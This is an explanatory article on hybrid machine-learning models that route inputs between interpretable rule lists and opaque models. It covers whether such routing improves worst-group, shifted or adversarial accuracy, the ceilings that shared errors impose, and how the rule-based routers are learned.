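# Combining interpretable and opaque models: whether routing between them improves worst-case accuracy

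## What a hybrid model is and what worst-case accuracy means

A hybrid model combines a machine-learning model whose whole decision process a person can read with one whose process a person cannot follow. A router decides which of the two answers each input. The readable model may be a short list of rules or a small decision tree, and the other is typically a neural network or a large collection of trees. Researchers have proposed hybrid models mostly for courts, medicine and finance, where people want to know the grounds for a decision. They usually aim to make as many decisions as possible readable while maintaining average accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that the system answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the system's accuracy for the group it serves worst, on data unlike its training data, or under deliberate manipulation. Whether combining the models improves worst-case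 accuracy is a separate and harder question, and most published results on hybrid models measure only average accuracy.

A small example shows the mechanics. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, trained a hybrid model on the COMPAS data, 6,150 records of criminal offenders in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. (COMPAS itself is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.) The task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. The finished system works through four lines in order:

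1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffence.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffence.
4. Otherwise, use the answer of a random forest.

A random forest is a set of decision trees, often hundreds, whose votes decide the answer. A 35-year-old with two prior crimes matches the third rule, so the forest isn't used. A 35-year-old with four prior crimes matches none of the rules, so the forest makes the prediction. The forest also handles every 22-year-old, regardless of criminal record, because each rule requires an age of at least 24. On the test data, the three rules covered 42.7% of the people.

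### Interpretable and opaque parts

The three rules are the interpretable part of this system, and the forest is the opaque part, which most papers call the black box. Interpretable parts come in a few standard forms.

A linear regression multiplies each feature of the input, such as age or number of arrests, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a similar model, a scoring system with five whole-number terms that anyone can add up by hand. Two or more prior arrests add a point, an age of 18 to 24 at release adds a point, an age of 40 or over subtracts one, and two further items on arrest history add a point each. For a total score of s, the predicted risk of arrest within three years is 1/(1 + e^(1−s)). A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which gives a risk of 11.9%, and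 the maximum score of 4 gives a risk of 95.3%.

A decision tree is a branching sequence of yes-or-no questions. A tree for the same task might start with "more than three prior offences?", predict an arrest if the answer is yes, and otherwise go on to a question about age. A tree three questions deep has at most seven questions and eight endings, and classifying any one person takes at most three questions.

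A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, where the first match determines the prediction. Rudin gives one for the Florida data that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The hybrid above is similar, but its last line uses a forest where this list has a default prediction, so this list covers everyone without needing a forest.

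Even a model in a readable form, such as a decision tree, can be too large to read. Rudin notes that older methods for building trees may use 200 conditions, more than anyone can keep in mind, where five would give the same accuracy. She also distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for a human to comprehend from those that a company keeps secret. The COMPAS score is secret, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. In work on hybrid models, the opaque part is the complicated kind.

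### The formal definition

Ferry and colleagues write a hybrid model as a triple of a complex model h_c, a simple model h_s and a region Ω (omega) of the space of possible inputs. For an input x, the system's answer is

f(x) = h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and f(x) = h_c(x) otherwise.

In the COMPAS example, Ω is the set of people who match at least one of the three rules. The rules both define this region and give the answers inside it. Other designs are possible. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) presents one version with rules and another with a linear model.

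Coverage is the probability that an input falls in Ω:

C = P(x ∈ Ω), for x drawn at random from the population D.

Many papers call this quantity transparency. A model with a coverage of 0 is purely opaque, and one with a coverage of 1 is purely interpretable. Since nobody knows D exactly, researchers estimate coverage by counting. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) does this too, using the same definition and reprinting the COMPAS list as its illustration. Coverage depends on both the region and the population. The three rules cover 42.7% of the Broward County test records, but nobody under 24.

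### Averaging, routing and kinds of router

A system can also combine two models by averaging their estimates for every input. If one model estimated a person's risk of reoffending at 0.2 and the other at 0.7, an equally weighted average would be 0.45. The opaque model influences every answer, so no answer is fully interpretable. A router, also called a gate, instead selects one model for each input, so the forest has no influence on answers inside Ω. The term "ensemble" covers both methods.

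Averaging and routing also handle errors differently. Averaging can cancel errors when the two models err in opposite directions, but a badly wrong estimate from either one pulls the average toward it. Routing can't cancel errors because only one model answers each input. The routed system has the same error as that model, so its accuracy depends on sending each input to the model that handles it better.

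Routers differ in the information they use. The COMPAS router uses only the input, choosing a model based on a person's age and prior crimes before either model makes a prediction. This makes the routing itself interpretable, since anyone can work out in advance which people the forest will handle.

Another design uses the first model's confidence, a probability it produces with each answer. If the confidence is above a threshold, say 0.9, the system keeps the answer. If it is below, the system defers, meaning that it passes the input to the next model. A chain of such models is called a cascade. A cascade doesn't need a region of inputs defined by hand, but it depends on the first model having low confidence on the inputs it gets wrong. An input that the first model gets wrong with a confidence of 0.97 never reaches the second model.

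In control engineering, the router often checks a safety condition instead, and the order of the models tends to be reversed. A complex learned controller runs by default, and a simpler backup takes over when a check fails. In an interview piece by Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Thomas Dietterich recommends this type of arrangement, in which the system detects when a mistake is probably under way and switches to a more reliable strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby, in a position paper on the assurance of AI systems, likewise want engineers to concentrate more on the "safe use of AI" than on "safe AI". The check is the weak point of this design. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a driver-assistance system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather, with a detector that checks whether those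 conditions hold. If the detector relies on a learned vision component, the whole system inherits that component's mistakes.

### Three worst cases

In Frueh's article, George Pappas, the engineer who chaired the National Academies committee, says machine-learning researchers may be content with 95 or 97% accuracy, while designers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. Dietterich adds that the researchers have generally looked at the average case and the designers at the worst case.

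"Worst case" has at least three meanings in this literature. The first two share a mathematical form, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out in terms of loss. In terms of accuracy it reads:

worst-case accuracy = the minimum, over all Q in a set 𝒬, of the accuracy on data from Q.

Each Q is a population the system might be used on. If 𝒬 contains only the population the training data came from, the formula gives ordinary average accuracy.

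**Worst group.** Here 𝒬 contains every possible mixture of some predefined groups. Accuracy on a mixture is never lower than accuracy on its worst group, so the minimum over 𝒬 is the system's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues measured this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training a neural network to tell blond hair from dark. They formed groups by hair colour and gender. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Adding a strong penalty on large network weights raised the average to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 37.8%. If a group makes up less than 1% of the data, a system can get every example in it wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

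Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can move in the same direction or in opposite directions. Both rose in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025). Ordinary training on income data reached an average accuracy of 0.55 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.08, while training aimed at the worst group reached 0.70 and 0.56. In the COMPAS hybrid, the forest makes every prediction for people under 24, so the system's accuracy for them equals the forest's, however good the three rules are.

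Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies report gives several causes. The training data may have gaps or come from a simulation. Statistical learning also tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and rare cases can become common. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients.

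A hypothetical example shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose model A is right on 97% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, and model B on 95% and 80%. If 5% of cases are rare, A has the higher average accuracy, 95.2% to 94.3%. If the share of rare cases grows to 40%, B is ahead by 89% to 82.2%, even though neither model has changed. Someone who replaced B with A based on the first test would have gained about one point of average accuracy before the shift and lost almost seven after it.

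**Adversarial change.** In the third sense, an opponent alters each input slightly to cause an error. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system answers correctly under every allowed change. Average accuracy depends only on answers to the unaltered test inputs, so two models could agree on all of those inputs and still differ widely in robust accuracy.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers 98 networks that their developers had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. These networks averaged 87.5% accuracy on untouched photographs and 53.4% under attack. The most robust one scored 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary network scored 99.5% on untouched photographs. On average, the defended networks were 7.6 points less accurate on untouched photographs than ordinary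 ones of the same or similar design, so here training for worst-case accuracy lowered average accuracy. Even the figures under attack may overstate worst-case accuracy, since they cover only a fixed set of four attack methods. A certificate is stronger because it proves that the answer stays the same for every change up to a stated size. According to the National Academies, methods for producing such proofs cover only restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

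In a hybrid model, a small change to an input can change the prediction, and it can also change which part of the model makes it. In the COMPAS list, a person with no prior crimes moves from the first rule to the forest if the recorded age drops from 30 to 29.

### The motive for combining, and Rudin's objection

One reason to expect a hybrid to do better than its parts is that people can check the readable part, although a readable rule can still be bad. Ferry and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to certify a rule list as safe on its region and have a committee of experts examine the opaque decisions outside it. The more cases the rule list covers, the less work the committee has. They offer this as a possibility, and it concerns errors that people could find and remove.

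The other reason is that simple and complex models may fail on different inputs. Wang and Lin argue that the model that performs best overall need not be the best everywhere, and that a simpler one may do as well or nearly as well in some region of the data. This is plausible, and a router that found such a region could benefit from it. But Wang and Lin, like Ferry and colleagues, build their systems by minimizing errors over the whole training set, together with penalties for complexity and low coverage. This objective targets average accuracy and does not protect small groups or unusual inputs.

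Rudin would go further and drop the opaque part altogether. She mainly criticizes the practice of keeping a black box and attaching a second model to explain it. The explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because then nobody would need the black box, and an explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases. A hybrid avoids this criticism because its rules make the decisions they cover, but it is still subject to her broader claim that in high-stakes decisions an interpretable model can usually replace the opaque one without losing accuracy.

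She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her three-rule list has error rates similar to those of the COMPAS score, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of the forms will contain an error. In her own work on failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the models and correcting the data. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position on high-stakes uses, for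 a reason more closely related to the worst case: even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

Wang and Lin grant that interpretable models sometimes match black boxes, but think they are more often less accurate on complicated tasks, and they design for those tasks. Ferry and colleagues answer the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth by noting that a hybrid lets one vary the coverage and measure how accuracy changes. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether interpretable models are less accurate on the task in hand. Rudin's advice looks right when a rule list already matches the forest's accuracy, since the forest would add only opacity, but there is a case for the hybrid when the rule list is less accurate.

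Her evidence from the comparison with COMPAS is limited, however, because it uses overall error rates. Two models with equal overall rates can differ greatly on their worst group or after a shift in the data, and either one could have the advantage.

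## What combining two models can gain in principle

Suppose a hybrid combines an interpretable model with an opaque one and serves two groups of people, A and B. The interpretable model is right 90% of the time on group A and 65% on group B. The opaque model is right 70% of the time on group A and 95% on group B. Worst-group accuracy is 65% for the interpretable model alone and 70% for the opaque model alone, so anyone who could use only one model and cared only about the worst group would pick the opaque one.

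Even a router that ignores the input can have a better worst case than either part alone. If it chooses between the parts by tossing a fair coin for each person, it is right for 80% of each group. No other fixed mixture has a better worst case. A router that uses the interpretable part with probability p, whatever the group, is right for 70 + 20p percent of group A and 95 − 30p percent of group B. Raising p increases accuracy for A but lowers it for B, so the worst case is best when the two are equal, at p = 1/2. A router that can tell the groups apart and always picks the better part for each raises the worst case to 90%.

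| System | Group A | Group B | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable part alone | 90% | 65% | 65% |
| Opaque part alone | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Coin toss between them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Perfect routing by group | 90% | 95% | 90% |

The coin toss could give two people with identical records different answers, which few courts would accept. It can also lower average accuracy. If group A makes up 80% of the population, the interpretable model alone averages 85%, the coin toss 80%, and perfect routing 91%.

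These limits apply to routing and not to averaging, which can cancel errors.

### How good the router has to be

Real routers make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the router picks the better model for a given person, and suppose for now that q is the same in both groups. Accuracy is then 70 + 20q percent in group A and 65 + 30q percent in group B.

At q = 1/6, group B reaches 70%, and above that point the hybrid has a better worst case than either part alone. This threshold is very low because the opaque part's weak group is A, where any use of the interpretable part raises accuracy, so the router only has to avoid losing too much accuracy on B. A coin toss (q = 1/2) is harder to beat, since it gives 80% on both groups. Below q = 1/2, the router picks the worse part more often than the better one, so a router with q = 0.3 would have a better worst case than either part and still do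 worse than a coin toss. At q = 0.75, accuracy is 85% on A and 87.5% on B.

The assumption of equal q matters a lot. Suppose group A is 95% of the population, and the router picks the better part for 95% of group A but only 10% of group B. It chooses correctly for about 91% of all people, and the hybrid's average accuracy is about 88%, against 71% for the opaque part alone. But the hybrid's worst-group accuracy is 68%, in group B, against 70% for the opaque part. A router beats the coin toss on worst-group accuracy only if it chooses better than chance in each group, which can't be inferred from its overall success rate.

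### When mixing cannot help

Now suppose the interpretable part is right on 80% of group A and 75% of group B, and the opaque part on 90% and 85%. Choosing between them by coin toss gives 85% and 80%. A router that picks the better part with probability q gives 80 + 10q and 75 + 10q, which is highest at q = 1, when it never uses the interpretable part. Routing by group can therefore do no better than the opaque part's worst-group accuracy of 85%. People might still want some decisions to be readable, but using the interpretable part for them would lower accuracy.

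Routing between two models can fail to improve worst-group accuracy even when each model is more accurate on one of the groups. Suppose the interpretable model scores 90% on group A and 60% on group B, while the opaque model scores 75% and 68%. Sending each group to the model that is more accurate on it gives 90% and 68%. If the groups are equal in size, average accuracy rises to 79%, from 75% for the interpretable model alone, but worst-group accuracy stays at the opaque model's 68%. Both models do worst on group B, and choosing between them by group cannot raise accuracy there above the higher of their two scores.

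### The ceiling set by shared errors

Groups are coarse, though. Within group A, the opaque part may be right about some of the people the interpretable part gets wrong, and a router that looked at individual inputs could use that. Even a perfect router of this kind fails where both parts fail, so its accuracy has a ceiling:

ceiling = 1 − P(both parts wrong).

In the first example, the interpretable part is wrong on 10% of group A and the opaque part on 30%. If the errors are independent, both parts are wrong on 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of inputs, so the ceiling is 97%. If the opaque part gets wrong everything that the interpretable part gets wrong, both are wrong on 10% and the ceiling is 90%, the same as the interpretable part's accuracy alone. If the errors never coincide, the ceiling is 100%.

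For cases in between, with error rates a and b and a correlation φ between the two models' errors,

P(both wrong) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.24 between different language models used as judges of other models' answers. With that correlation, both models would be wrong on 6.3% of group A, and the ceiling would be 93.7%, about halfway between the ceilings for independent and completely overlapping errors. Each group has its own ceiling, and the hybrid's worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the lowest one.

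A real router may not get near the ceiling, even when the ceiling is high. If errors on group A are independent, both parts are right on 63% of inputs, both are wrong on 3%, and exactly one is right on 34%. The interpretable part is right in 27 of those 34 points, so a router must choose correctly in more than 79% of the disagreements to beat always using the interpretable part.

Some of the gap between the better model's accuracy and the ceiling (the share of cases that at least one model gets right) may also be due to chance. If a model that is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task is paired with one that guesses at random, the guesses will be right on about half of the first model's errors. That raises the ceiling to 90%, but no router could predict which guesses will be right.

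### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a vote decides the output. The argument for its reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

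Students at two American universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random cases and compared 241 output values per case with those of a reference program, counting any mismatch as a failure.

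Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to the comparison in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20 failed on every one of those cases, so a perfect router between the two would have done no better than version 8 alone. Version 3 failed 2,297 times. A perfect router between version 3 and version 20, which failed 936 times, would still have failed 325 times. A perfect router between version 3 and version 22, the least reliable program with 9,656 failures, would have failed only 52 times. This is encouraging for hybrid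 models because a part with poor overall accuracy can still be the better partner. It also means that the two parts' separate accuracies don't determine how well a perfect router could do.

Some of the shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that other shared failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, that made versions fail on the same inputs. Critics of the experiment had blamed the students' working methods, but a NASA-led group with 20 other programs also found that failures were not independent.

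Knight and Leveson found that redundancy greatly reduced failures. A single version failed on average 700 times per million cases, while a vote among three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed about once. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

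*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It found 429 coincident failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, mainly because many used the circle through three points where the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Choosing partners at random therefore protected well against one very bad program, but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

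### Shared errors in machine-learning models

Machine-learning models often have much in common, since they may learn from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349, it happened 42% of the time, against 12.7% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

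This measure differs from the one that sets the ceiling, because a perfect router fails whenever both models are wrong, whether or not their answers match. Identical wrong answers are a further problem for systems that vote or that use disagreement as a warning. One pair of models from different companies were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, which puts the ceiling near 78%, and they gave the same wrong answer on almost all of those.

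Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be error.

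If a study counts how often two models are wrong on the same cases, that count sets a ceiling on the average accuracy of routing between them. *Deep ensemble learning for Alzheimers disease classification* (2019) gives such a count for a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and a decision tree, both usually readable. Out of 11,500 classifications, both models were right on 7,535, only the regression on 1,102, only the tree on 958, and neither on 1,905. The regression's accuracy was 75.1% and the tree's was 73.9%. At least one model was right in 83.4% of classifications, which is the ceiling for the pair. If their errors had been independent, the ceiling would have been 93.5%.

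In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a case by its most similar training examples. The models graded 82,332 records of network traffic by severity. They were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of the records, and both were wrong on 13.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 3.8%. The overlap lowers the highest accuracy that routing between them could reach from 96.2% to 86.6%. When the researchers enlarged the forest, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the overlap in errors grew, as it also did on a second dataset of hospital readmissions. Improving one model may therefore raise the hybrid's accuracy by less than it raises that model's own.

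*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment on German road signs in which routing mistakes can be separated from shared errors. Chaining three neural networks, none of them interpretable, raised average accuracy from 62.5% for the first network to 67.3%. The routers withheld 3,963 images from the first two networks and left them to the third, which classified 700 correctly. On another 1,119, one of the earlier networks had the right answer, so a better router could have prevented those errors. The remaining 2,144 were shared errors, which all three networks got wrong.

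The most useful measurement for hybrid models would be the share of inputs that a readable model and a neural network both get wrong, but there is little evidence on this. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) comes closest. On Californian house prices, the errors of a linear regression correlated significantly with those of two small neural networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the errors of a logistic regression correlated only weakly to moderately with those of every other model, including the neural networks. This suggests more room for routing to improve accuracy on images than on tables of numbers, but the researchers did not tune their models for accuracy and used only 500 test photographs. They also reported the overlap as correlations, whereas calculating a ceiling on routing accuracy requires the share itself.

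*Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) reports a more hopeful figure. On one dataset, at least one other model was right in over 70% of the cases that BERT or RoBERTa, two neural language models, got wrong. The other models included tree ensembles, but the figure does not isolate their contribution. The rates were generally lower on a second dataset.

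These averages don't give the ceiling for the worst group, which can be much lower. The network data of McDonnell and colleagues allow a rough check, because 422 of the records belong to the most severe class. The forest alone recognised 72.3% of them and the nearest-neighbour model 25.6%. The combined system took the more severe answer when the two models disagreed, so it recognised one of these records whenever either model did. It recognised 74.4%, only about two points more than the forest, and a perfect router could do no better on that class. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave an overall accuracy of 80.8%, slightly higher than either model alone, but recognised only 51.0% of the most severe records.

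## How rule-based routers are learned and what is proved about them

A perfect router would send each input to whichever part of the model is right about it, but a real router can only be learned from training data. In the best-studied hybrid models, the router consists of the same rules that give the interpretable answers, as in the COMPAS example, so choosing the rules determines both the routing and those answers.

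This design has a drawback for worst-case accuracy, because a rule in such a list can give a label but can't send anyone to the opaque part. If a rule is right about most of the people it matches and wrong about a few, those few reach the opaque part only if someone narrows the rule.

### The common objective

Most methods for learning the rules minimise some version of the same sum. For n training records it is

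objective = (errors of the whole system)/n + λ × (number of rules) + μ × (share of records that no rule covers).

The first term counts errors by both parts. The second penalizes long rule lists, and the third penalizes leaving records to the opaque part. The designer sets the penalty weights, λ and μ.

Suppose there are 1,000 training records, and a candidate rule would cover 200 people whom a random forest now handles but make five more mistakes on them than the forest does. Adding the rule raises the error term by 0.005 and, with λ = 0.01, the rule term by 0.01, for a total of 0.015. It also lowers the uncovered share by 0.2. With μ = 0.1, this reduces the sum by 0.02, so the rule is added. With μ = 0.05, the reduction is only 0.01, so the rule is left out. The sum would be the same whichever people the five extra mistakes affected.

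Wang and Lin count the conditions in the rules instead of the number of rules, because a long rule can fit a few training records by chance. HybridCORELS, by Ferry and colleagues, requires the rules to cover a fixed minimum share of records instead of penalizing uncovered records.

### Training the opaque part first or second

Designers usually train the opaque part first, on all the data, and then fit the rules. The learning algorithm uses the opaque part's predictions to find the training records that the opaque part gets wrong, and can add a rule that corrects some of them. It needs nothing else from the opaque part, which Wang and Lin see as an advantage when a model's owner doesn't want to reveal how it works.

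A large random forest often fits its own training data almost perfectly. If the rules are learned from those same records, they may be based on few examples of the errors the forest will make on new people.

Ferry and colleagues propose the opposite order as well. They learn the rules first and then train the opaque part to do well on the inputs that the rules leave over. Training it on those inputs alone would be risky when coverage is high, because few records would remain. Instead they train it on every record and give the uncovered ones more weight:

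wᵢ = e^(γuᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γuⱼ), where uᵢ is 1 if no rule covers record i and 0 otherwise.

At γ = 0 all records have equal weight. An uncovered record counts 2.72 times as much as a covered one at γ = 1, and 7.39 times as much at γ = 2. If the rules cover 750 of 1,000 records, the other 250 have 25% of the total weight at γ = 0, 47.5% at γ = 1 and 71% at γ = 2. In the experiments of Ferry and colleagues, moderate values of γ helped most often, and high values could cause overfitting.

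The drawback of this specialisation is that the rules can no longer correct the opaque part's errors, because the algorithm chooses the rules before the opaque part is trained. Training both parts at once might combine the advantages, but Ferry and colleagues leave that for later work, partly because it would tie the method to one kind of opaque part.

### Local search

With 300 candidate rules there are 2^300 possible rule sets, far too many to try them all. The two older methods therefore start with one rule set and make small random changes to it. Both train the opaque model first.

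*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) introduced Hybrid Rule Sets, which have a set of positive rules and a set of negative rules. The system predicts "yes" for anyone who matches a positive rule, "no" for anyone else who matches a negative rule, and leaves the rest to the opaque model. In Wang's heart disease example, one positive rule matches people under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178. Another combines high cholesterol with two other test results. The only negative rule matches people over 40 whose chest pain is not coded as type 4 in the dataset. If a 50-year-old matches both the cholesterol rule and the negative rule, the system predicts heart disease because it applies positive rules first.

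The search begins with no rules at all, which is the opaque part alone. At each step it makes one of three kinds of change, with roughly equal probability:

1. It removes a rule, to make the model simpler.
2. It adds a rule, to raise coverage.
3. It picks a training record that the system gets wrong and tries to repair the mistake. If the opaque part made the mistake, the search adds a rule with the correct label. If a positive rule made it, the search removes that rule. If a negative rule made it, the search either removes that rule or adds a positive rule that overrides it.

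The search keeps any change that lowers the objective. It keeps a change that raises the objective by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. When T is 0.01, it keeps a change that raises the objective by 0.01 about 37% of the time, and when T is 0.001, about once in 22,000 tries. Accepting bad changes early on helps the search escape rule sets that no single change can improve.

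Wang also shortens the search with some simple bounds. If the best objective so far is 0.25 and each rule adds a penalty of 0.01, a better model can't have more than 25 rules, because the penalties alone would exceed 0.25. Another bound discards, before the search, every positive rule that matches fewer than λn records, where λ is the penalty per rule and n is the number of records. Such a rule couldn't correct enough errors to offset its penalty. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, every positive rule must match at least 100 records.

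*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) presents Companion Rule Lists, which use a single list of rules ordered from most to least accurate. The opaque model can take over after any rule, so a list of four rules gives five systems with different coverage. Pan and colleagues wanted the user to choose where the opaque model takes over, even separately for each input.

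Since the designer doesn't know what coverage users will want, the method looks for a list that does well across all levels. It maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage,

area = ½ Σₘ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁)(Cₘ − Cₘ₋₁),

minus a penalty for each rule. Here Aₘ and Cₘ are the accuracy and coverage of the system that uses only the first m rules. The search starts from three rules and at each step adds a rule, removes one, swaps the positions of two, or replaces one with a new candidate. It accepts changes for the worse in much the same way as Wang's search.

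Pan and colleagues give an example of predicting delinquency from a survey of young people. The last column of this table is derived from their figures for each rule.

| Rule | Share of records | Rule's accuracy | Opaque part's accuracy on the same records | Loss in average accuracy after this rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 points |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
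| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

Using all four rules lowers average accuracy by only about one percentage point, but accuracy for the people the fourth rule covers drops by 19 points, to little better than a coin toss. This drop barely affects an objective based on the average, because these people make up 2.6% of the records.

Random search also makes coverage hard to control. When Ferry and colleagues reran Hybrid Rule Sets on census income data, coverage jumped from zero to about 50% as the penalty for uncovered records passed 0.01. With Companion Rule Lists on the COMPAS data, in half of the runs a user who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75%.

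### Branch and bound

HybridCORELS replaces the random search with a systematic one. Ferry and colleagues built it on CORELS, an existing algorithm that finds the best rule list for a given set of candidate rules. For COMPAS they had 230 candidates, which allow about 12 million ordered lists of three rules and more than 600 billion of five. The algorithm arranges these lists as a tree, in which each branch adds one rule to the end of a list. It cuts off branches that can't contain the best list.

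To decide what to cut, it calculates the lowest objective that any extension of a list r could reach:

lower bound = (errors of r on the records it covers + unavoidable errors on the rest)/n + λ(|r| + 1).

Here |r| is the number of rules in the list. Unavoidable errors come from people with identical records but different outcomes. If ten people have identical records and seven of them reoffend, any model gets at least three of them wrong.

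For example, a list of two rules might make 150 errors on a dataset of 1,000 records, with at least 30 more errors unavoidable on the records the rules don't cover. With λ = 0.01, no longer list that begins with these rules can score below 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. If the algorithm has already found a list that scores 0.20, it can skip all such lists.

The user sets a minimum coverage, say 70%, and the algorithm records a list as the best so far only if it covers at least that much. The weight μ is kept only to break ties and is too small to outweigh even one error. The algorithm returns the best possible list on the training data among those that use the candidate rules and meet the minimum. Coverage on new data may differ slightly from what the user asked for.

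HybridCORELS has two versions. HybridCORELS-Post trains the opaque part first and uses its actual errors in the objective, so the guarantee applies to the whole system. HybridCORELS-Pre learns the rules first, so it has to assume that the opaque part will later make only the unavoidable errors. The whole system is optimal only if this holds. Under that assumption, another rule can only do harm, so the algorithm stops adding rules once it reaches the minimum coverage.

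### A greedy choice of rules

Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, use a simpler algorithm that picks one rule at a time and never revises earlier choices. The designer sets a target coverage and a minimum number of records for each rule. At each step, the algorithm considers the rules that match at least this minimum number of records that no rule covers yet. It adds the rule with the lowest error rate on the records it matches, then sets those records aside. Once the list reaches the target coverage, the opaque model handles the remaining records.

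Suppose there are 1,000 records and a rule must match at least 100 of them. Rule A matches 300 records and gets 30 wrong, rule B matches 200 and gets 10 wrong, and rule C matches 60 and gets none wrong. Rule C matches too few records, so the algorithm takes B, whose mistake rate is 5%. If B also matched 100 of A's records, including five of A's errors, A is left with 200 records and 25 errors. Its mistake rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, so another rule may now rank ahead of it.

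The algorithm picks rules without using the opaque part, which could lead to a worse choice in this example. If the opaque part is right about all 200 of B's records, adding B gives the system ten new errors. If the opaque part is wrong about 50 of A's remaining 200, adding A removes 25. The algorithm still picks B first. Frost and colleagues use the opaque part afterwards, to decide where to end the list. They keep as many rules as they can while the whole system's error on separate validation data stays within half a percentage point of the opaque part's.

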